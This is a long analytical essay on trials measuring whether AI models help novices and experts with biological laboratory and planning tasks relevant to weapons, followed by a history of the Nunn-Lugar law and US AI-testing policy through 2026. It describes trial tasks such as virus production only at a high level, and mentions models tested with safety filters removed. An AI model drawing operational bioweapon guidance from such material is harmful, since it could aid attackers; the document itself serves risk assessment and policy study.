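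No ethics board would let beginners practise on a dangerous pathogen, so researchers pick a harmless task that needs similar skills. The result's relevance to weapons depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos employees attempted a common three-day laboratory exercise. They had to put a gene for proinsulin, the substance the body turns into insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin and prepare a sample for testing. None of them had done this kind of work before. Each person worked alone, with materials and equipment supplied. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five could use only the internet.

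On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. Fisher's exact test shows how easily luck could produce such a gap. Suppose that ChatGPT made no difference, and that the same four people would have succeeded in either group. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. In 50 of these, three of the four are in the AI group, and in 5 all four are. Results that favour the other group by as much are equally common, so the probability of a gap at least this large is

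(50 + 5 + 5 + 50) / 210 ≈ 0.52

Luck alone would produce such a gap more than half the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of at least four people would have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

People who failed could try again. According to the paper's text, one internet user succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, but the total is given as three out of five. The table of individual results accounts for the difference, since it shows that two more internet users passed the remaining steps, not one. It also shows that the final test found no proinsulin in the samples from one of the three internet users who finished and one of the four AI users who did. Romero-Severson and colleagues define success as detecting proinsulin, so by their definition three of the five people with AI succeeded and two of the five without it.

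Staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so the pilot cannot show how far either group would have got without that help. The paper calls the results consistent with uplift. Five months earlier, a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter item about the partnership with OpenAI, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), had said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", a claim that a pilot with ten participants is too small to support.

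### Counting successes or watching people

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They think researchers should instead record in detail how participants use the AI and where they go wrong. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. These mistakes gave the team an idea for a safeguard that a count of successes would not have suggested: models could refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory machines.

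But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, because random assignment evens out these differences only in large groups. Watching someone succeed with a chatbot also can't show whether they would have succeeded without it. Two of the five internet users succeeded without one.

The team's own rule of thumb also calls for large groups. It sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1 per cent, the group needs about 100 people, which the team considers a reasonable start for detecting uplift that happens about 1 per cent of the time. However, an attacker's persistence has no obvious connection with how often AI helps. Even if one person in a hundred succeeds only because of AI, a group of 100 has only about a 63 per cent chance of including such a person.

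Researchers do not have to choose between the two approaches, since they can count successes and keep the chat logs as well.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups could spend four hours a day in the laboratory on 39 days.

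Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus in cells. This virus cannot reproduce on its own and is generally easier to make than influenza. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not switch to a more favourable one later.

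Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The p-value is 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four. The rates for each task come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
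| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10 per cent | 7 per cent |
| All three core tasks | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), but leaving out those who dropped out may have made the two groups less comparable. The team also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5 per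 cent level.

AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who gets far in a task counts as a success at every step along the way. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might slightly lower the success rate or more than double it.

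The trial could not narrow this down because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the formula used earlier for wargames, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take, in each group,

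(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 317 people

The Los Alamos team judged that its task was too easy for people without AI, which left little room for AI to improve their results. Future trials will need longer pilots to find a task of the right difficulty.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

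| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 17 virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest on both figures, but they expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is close to the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The sample is too small to show which group is generally better at such forecasts.

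The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent. Making novices five times as likely to succeed would only about double the forecasters' estimate, presumably because they think much of the danger comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

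The median forecast for a real repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6 to 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters agreed this closely after seeing the results and one another's answers. They could still be wrong, and most of them had guessed too high for the first trial.

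### Trials on paper

In most trials of AI and biology, participants have answered questions or written plans at a desk. In a RAND study published in January 2024, small teams planned fictional biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with one of two chatbots as well. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The chatbots dated from 2023 and often refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

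Anthropic later ran a similar trial with its safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

The broadest test of novices is by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Starting from an accuracy of 5 per cent, the odds with AI are

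4.16 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.22, which is an accuracy of 0.22/1.22 ≈ 18 per cent

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while specialists without AI scored 22 per cent. Novices with AI beat specialists on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison.

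The results call for caution because only ten people answered all the shorter questions and some participants had experience in testing language models. AI also gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where the average score was 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed the task AI helps with most, finding the right source.

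AISI reports a similar effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use and success at growing cells. Neither finding about amount of use shows cause and effect, because participants chose how much to use the AI.

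In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the experiment fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result. The twelve biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the six with only the internet. The best procedure still had two, so none would have worked.

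Ten biologists using the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The earlier group could spread its work over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with about ten people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. In a second Anthropic trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no comparison group working without AI, so the graders had to guess how much the model had contributed.

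### Why paper and laboratory results differ

Better models cannot explain why AI helped so much more on paper, because the two largest trials of novices used nearly the same ones.

| Trial | Setting | Participants | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | 153 novices | OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks |
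| Zhang and colleagues | Desk | 57 novices | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Anthropic, virus procedure | Desk | 28 biologists | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview |

One explanation is that a novice at a desk can copy an answer without understanding it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so participants would often have done better by relying more on the models' answers. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

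Bad advice was another cause. When participants asked which DNA fragments and materials they needed, the models often gave wrong answers. AI users submitted their first orders sooner than internet users but were no more likely to order the right things. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the chat transcripts and found, for example, that one model recommended the wrong fragments and the wrong way of joining them. They conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding participants back. This matters for predictions because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can make up for poor manual skills. A specialist might also have noticed the mistakes. Most test questions are written by experts in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask.

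The core tasks also demanded several successes from the same person. If success at each task were independent, the internet group's rates would imply that about 1 per cent of people complete all three:

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.01

The actual figure was 6.6 per cent. Some people are good at every step, as with Mueller's twenty steps to a nuclear bomb, and in this trial nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with cells. The final result therefore depended on a few capable people in each group, and one more or one fewer would have changed it noticeably.

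More than half of the internet group grew human cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, so the trial does not show that inexperience is a reliable protection. This supports Jia and colleagues' warning to biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. However, Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to arrange all of this alone.

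### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whom to test. The case for novices is that there are so many of them. As a rough guide,

extra attacks ≈ number of would-be attackers × rise in each one's chance of success

If there are a thousand untrained would-be attackers for every one with a biology doctorate, raising the novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds as many successful attacks as raising the biologists' chance by 10 points. No trial with a few hundred people could detect such a small rise. A result like Active Site's can therefore show that AI does not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out that AI helps one in several thousand.

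The argument for testing experts is that they can ask precise questions and spot mistakes, so they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. A trial that tests only novices might therefore detect the risk late. Not all of the best-known attackers were beginners. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on an army researcher. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

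Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and their skills vary widely. Researchers can have each person do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, so that everyone is compared with themselves. Zhang and colleagues alternated conditions in this way for ten of their novices. Finding two equally hard tasks is difficult, however. Researchers can also sort participants by skill beforehand. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial that AISI commissioned, studied uplift in hacking among 157 people in different skill tiers between September 2025 and January 2026.

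### Keeping up with the models

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of that year's models, or one with experienced biologists as participants. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It has not settled whether a model can replace the rare specialists needed to make a new kind of weapon, but thinks this is unlikely. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees, but notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It recommends larger human trials and independent checks.

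In an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the Active Site trial proposes running large trials about twice a year. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was under way. Under the proposal, companies would still use quick question sets for each release, and the trials would periodically show what the scores mean in practice. A company could then tighten the safeguards on a model that proved more helpful than expected, but not on an open-weight model, which it cannot recall.

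The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known set of biology questions. The co-author thinks finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. This one took a team of four more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. A repeat could directly measure how much difference the extra year has made by giving one group the models of mid-2025, if they are still available, and another group the newest models.

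## How findings reach policy

Congress often orders a study when it wants an outside opinion on a danger. The National Academies carried out two such studies, one on the probability of nuclear war and one on its effects on the climate. The sponsor sets the question, which is why the climate committee left out fallout. A law can also require an agency to assess a danger, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act does, but nobody has to use the assessment, and officials made little use of the ones on bioterrorism.

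Briefings bring findings closer to decision-makers. Strategic Command's weekly summary of the risk that deterrence will fail goes directly to the defence secretary, though few others can correct it. Testimony to Congress is usually public, and opponents can call their own witnesses, but a scientist may get only five minutes to explain years of work.

Some researchers join the government and carry out their own recommendations. Ashton Carter, a physicist, directed a Harvard research centre in 1991. By 1993 he was an assistant secretary of defence, in charge of a programme that the centre had recommended. Steve Fetter, another arms control specialist, worked with Carter at the Pentagon in those years, according to Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*. Such moves put people who understand the research in charge of the policy. The prospect of a government job also gives scholars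 who want one a reason not to offend the people who make appointments.

### The Harvard study and the Nunn-Lugar law

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, was collapsing. American intelligence counted 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), a collection of declassified documents.

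*Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) examined what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. It described how the state guarded and commanded its arsenal, and how revolution, secession or civil disorder could undo those controls. It recommended that the United States help the successor states keep the weapons safe. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for the work.

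Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly after the coup and was already convinced that America had to help the Soviet Union. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid and on transporting, storing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The White House did little to support the plan, and many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

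The idea became law within a month:

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, then stays behind to draft a bill with three of their aides |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the measure by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |
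| 26 December | The Soviet Union formally ceases to exist |

Congress let the Pentagon transfer $400 million from its operating accounts in the first year, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that later criticised the programme. American contractors and specialists, including some from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, then helped move warheads to secure sites in Russia and improve protection there.

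### What else moved the Senate

*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a historian's review of the evidence, compares a bill that Congress rejected before hearing about the Harvard study to the control in an experiment. After hearing about the study, Congress accepted a similar plan less than two weeks later. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had ever seen in the Senate.

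The comparison suggests that the briefing mattered, but other things had changed too. Lugar's support made the new bill bipartisan. Its sponsors also presented it as a way to protect Americans from loose nuclear weapons, which was easier to defend than aid. Some of the votes had little to do with either argument. Carter and William Perry, a Stanford researcher who attended the first briefing, later wrote that senators' motives at the breakfast were mixed, and that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

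Soviet officials had asked for help too. In late October Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and buildings to store and dismantle its weapons safely. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose dissertation Soskis draws on, found that Soviet visitors did more than anyone to convey a sense of crisis. But Mikhailov gave this warning before the first bill failed, so it cannot have been enough by itself.

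Nunn and Lugar's staff were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got such a law passed without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. A former member of the Harvard team told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have lacked the content for its response without the study, but that the team could never have turned its ideas into law without the senators. Most of the evidence comes from participants or from the foundations that funded the work, and both have reason to overstate their role. Even so, Soskis quotes a case study that calls it "a gross oversimplification" to attribute the law directly to the grants.

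By December 2009 the programme had helped to eliminate 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines, according to Lugar. Russia would have scrapped some of these anyway, because of arms control treaties and the cost of keeping them.

It is much harder to show that the programme prevented a theft. Three days after Bush signed the law, Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of 25,000 weapons, they could lose 250. The National Security Archive treats this as a prediction and credits the programme for the fact that no warhead was lost. But Cheney's figure was an illustration, and the CIA had judged that September that Soviet controls were generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a civil war, which never came. The absence of thefts is therefore weak evidence that the programme prevented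 any, though in 1991 nobody could be sure that the country would break up peacefully.

### Did the research change the decision?

The Nunn-Lugar case suggests checking what officials thought before they saw the research, preferably from votes, drafts or letters of the time, and whether the decision contains anything specific to the study. The Senate's change of course between 13 and 25 November is documented, but accounts of who persuaded whom rely on memory. Carter helped to draft the bill, so some of the study's ideas probably entered it directly, but Soskis could not establish how many.

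Asking what officials would have done if the research had reached the opposite conclusion also helps show whether it influenced policy. The Pentagon used its 1985 report on nuclear winter to support missile defences it already wanted, and it would have been unlikely to give them up if the forecast had been milder.

Citations are poor evidence of influence, because officials also cite research that agrees with them. Bayes' theorem shows how poor:

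odds of influence after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the study mattered ÷ chance if it did not)

Suppose that one study in five changes a decision, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose too that officials cite 90 per cent of the studies that changed their minds and 60 per cent of those that merely suited them. After a citation, the odds are

0.25 × (0.9/0.6) = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 per cent

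The citation raises the probability that the study mattered by only seven percentage points. A recorded change of position soon after a briefing would be stronger evidence. If such a change occurs in half of the cases where a study mattered and in one in twenty where it did not, it raises the odds tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but reversals are better evidence than citations whenever they are rare without the research.

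By this standard, the evidence of influence is stronger for the Harvard study than for Dark Winter. Biodefence spending rose greatly after Dark Winter, but the attacks of September 2001 also came after it and may explain the rise. The evidence is weaker still for most of the bioterrorism assessments, since officials often could not document any use of them.

Research that arrives early can also affect when a law passes. If the law passed in December 1991 had been delayed until June 1992, Soviet weapons would have gone without American help for the first months after the country broke up. Anyone who asks only whether the law would have passed eventually will miss this effect.

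### AI testing from 2023 to 2025

American policy on AI testing has changed direction several times. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. The order also directed the Department of Energy to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

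A presidential memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, 120 days to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to build automated tests, a way for human experts to probe models, and secure systems that could run both classified and unclassified tests. The memorandum gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, the same deadline for classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NNSA had been testing Claude since April, so the memorandum expanded nuclear testing that had already begun.

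The 120 days ran out on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Donald Trump had repealed the 2023 order on 20 January, the day he took office. The nuclear work continued, and in August the NNSA and Anthropic announced their classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept government testing but made CAISI the lead, with the laboratories in a supporting role. CAISI was to work with companies and with agencies that had expertise in particular weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

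### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". The order has no equivalent provisions for testing models' nuclear, biological or chemical abilities.

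Companies can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals. Public release may be later still. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

Thirty days is enough to run question sets many times, but not to repeat a trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks of laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, and that it will miss others if companies do not take part or the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

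The scheme is nominally voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to cooperate if they know the government can restrict their models. In the same month, according to Fortune (2026), the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had improved their security.

The White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those break-ins may have kept officials' attention on hacking more than any laboratory result did. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which research it relies on.

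### The accord and the rival bills

On 29 September the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees them all. The risks to monitor include hacking and biological and chemical threats. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and government laboratories have no role in the four layers. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

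Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies to help test AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

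*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, would give the laboratories their largest role. They would join NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies in setting hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

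The paper's model is the way the Department of Energy classifies its nuclear facilities. Analysts divide the amount of each radioactive material in a building, *q*, by a threshold for that material, *T*, and add up the results. The building reaches a hazard category when

q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

A store with half the threshold amount of one material and six-tenths of another scores 1.1, so it needs the stricter safeguards. This scoring works because people can weigh plutonium and physicists can calculate how much harm a given amount could do. An AI model has no equivalent of weight, and its test scores depend on the questions and on the instructions and tools that testers give it.

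Biosafety levels, which the paper also cites, are a closer match. Experts assign them by judging how dangerous a microbe is and what people plan to do with it. AI hazard levels could work the same way if the agencies revised them often. The laboratories would be indispensable for the nuclear part. Sandia and Livermore also have useful experience in computer security and biology, but their weapons archives would be little help in deciding when a model might escape human control.

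### Who does what now

| Body | Role in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Leads the classified tests of hacking ability; its director decides which models are covered |
| CAISI | Evaluates models under voluntary agreements with companies |
| NNSA and its laboratories | Provide nuclear expertise and secure sites for testing |
| Energy secretary | Works with defence and intelligence officials to help companies protect data centres and AI technology |
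| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse where government and industry share and fix software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Directs the defence of civilian federal networks |
| Outside auditors | Will check companies' controls under the accord |

The energy secretary's task comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the June order. The order does not name the Department of Energy. The laboratories therefore advise on what information models contain about nuclear weapons, but have no formal say in whether a company may release a model.

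The national laboratories are more prominent as users of AI. Through the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy is combining the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in a single system. The department already uses AI agents across the laboratories and wants to link them in a wider network, according to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026).

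Britain has a simpler arrangement. AISI, part of the science ministry, tests models for chemical, biological and hacking abilities, so a minister can get one body's view of several dangers. An American official has to combine classified NSA results, CAISI evaluations and advice from the NNSA. The government gave AISI no legal power to make companies cooperate, so it too depends on their goodwill.

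### Partners who are also judges

Critics can object that the laboratories test products from companies they depend on. Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers, Livermore gave thousands of its staff access to Claude in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the Genesis Mission. A laboratory that judged a model harshly might lose early access to the next one, or embarrass managers who had chosen the model for their own scientists.

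Los Alamos gets most of its money from the weapons budget, which gives it some protection from AI companies' influence. Its interests also do not always favour the companies, since a laboratory that finds a danger can ask for funds to study it. The one error in its newsletter did not favour OpenAI either, because it overstated the evidence that an OpenAI model had helped novices and so made the model look more dangerous.

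These two biases will not reliably cancel out, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell which was stronger. It would help to set the threshold before the test and to keep the testers separate from the staff who buy and use the models. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's warheads and could also review each other's AI tests, although both now work with the same companies.

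### Standards that nobody outside can read

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the August framework secret "baffling", Fortune reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

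The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since companies could train models to pass published tests. It could still explain how it chose the threshold and publish as much about the tests as AISI does about its own.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres with security clearances would assess the tests and the agencies would keep the final decision. It suggests four centres, including MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which outsiders cannot currently check. The laboratories that design warheads have the same legal form but are not among the four.

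Reviewers with clearances can find errors, as the National Research Council's committee did when it reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The proposed centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they are less independent of the government. One of them, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA, whose tests it would be checking. A panel with some members from outside the defence agencies would be more convincing.

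In 1991, a Harvard team set out its account of Soviet weapons in a book that anyone could read. Senators could compare the account with what Soviet officials told them and with their own intelligence briefings, so they did not have to take it on trust.

### Fewer people to do the work

Government expertise can disappear quickly. In February 2025 the Department of Energy reportedly dismissed about 300 NNSA staff, then tried to bring nearly all of them back within days. The homeland security office that used the bioterrorism assessments has closed, and CAISI's budget is small. The June order added tasks but no money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

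A defender of the cuts might argue that most of the expertise is outside the federal workforce. The scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore work for contractors, so federal dismissals do not remove them, and the weapons budget is large. AI companies employ far more machine-learning specialists than the government could afford, and non-profit groups now run some of the best tests in biology.

Private groups can carry out some tests, but somebody in government still has to commission them, notice when a result is weak and explain it to a minister or president. Private groups cannot lawfully hold the information needed for nuclear tests. Money for making plutonium pits does not pay for those tests or keep biologists at an agency that buys vaccines.

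Experts on the Soviet arsenal were available in 1991 partly because foundations had funded research on it for years. Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989 for work that included cooperation with Moscow. Neither foundation could have known that senators would need a bill drafted in an afternoon. MacArthur has since stopped funding nuclear policy, and a government wanting such a study today would have fewer university specialists to call.
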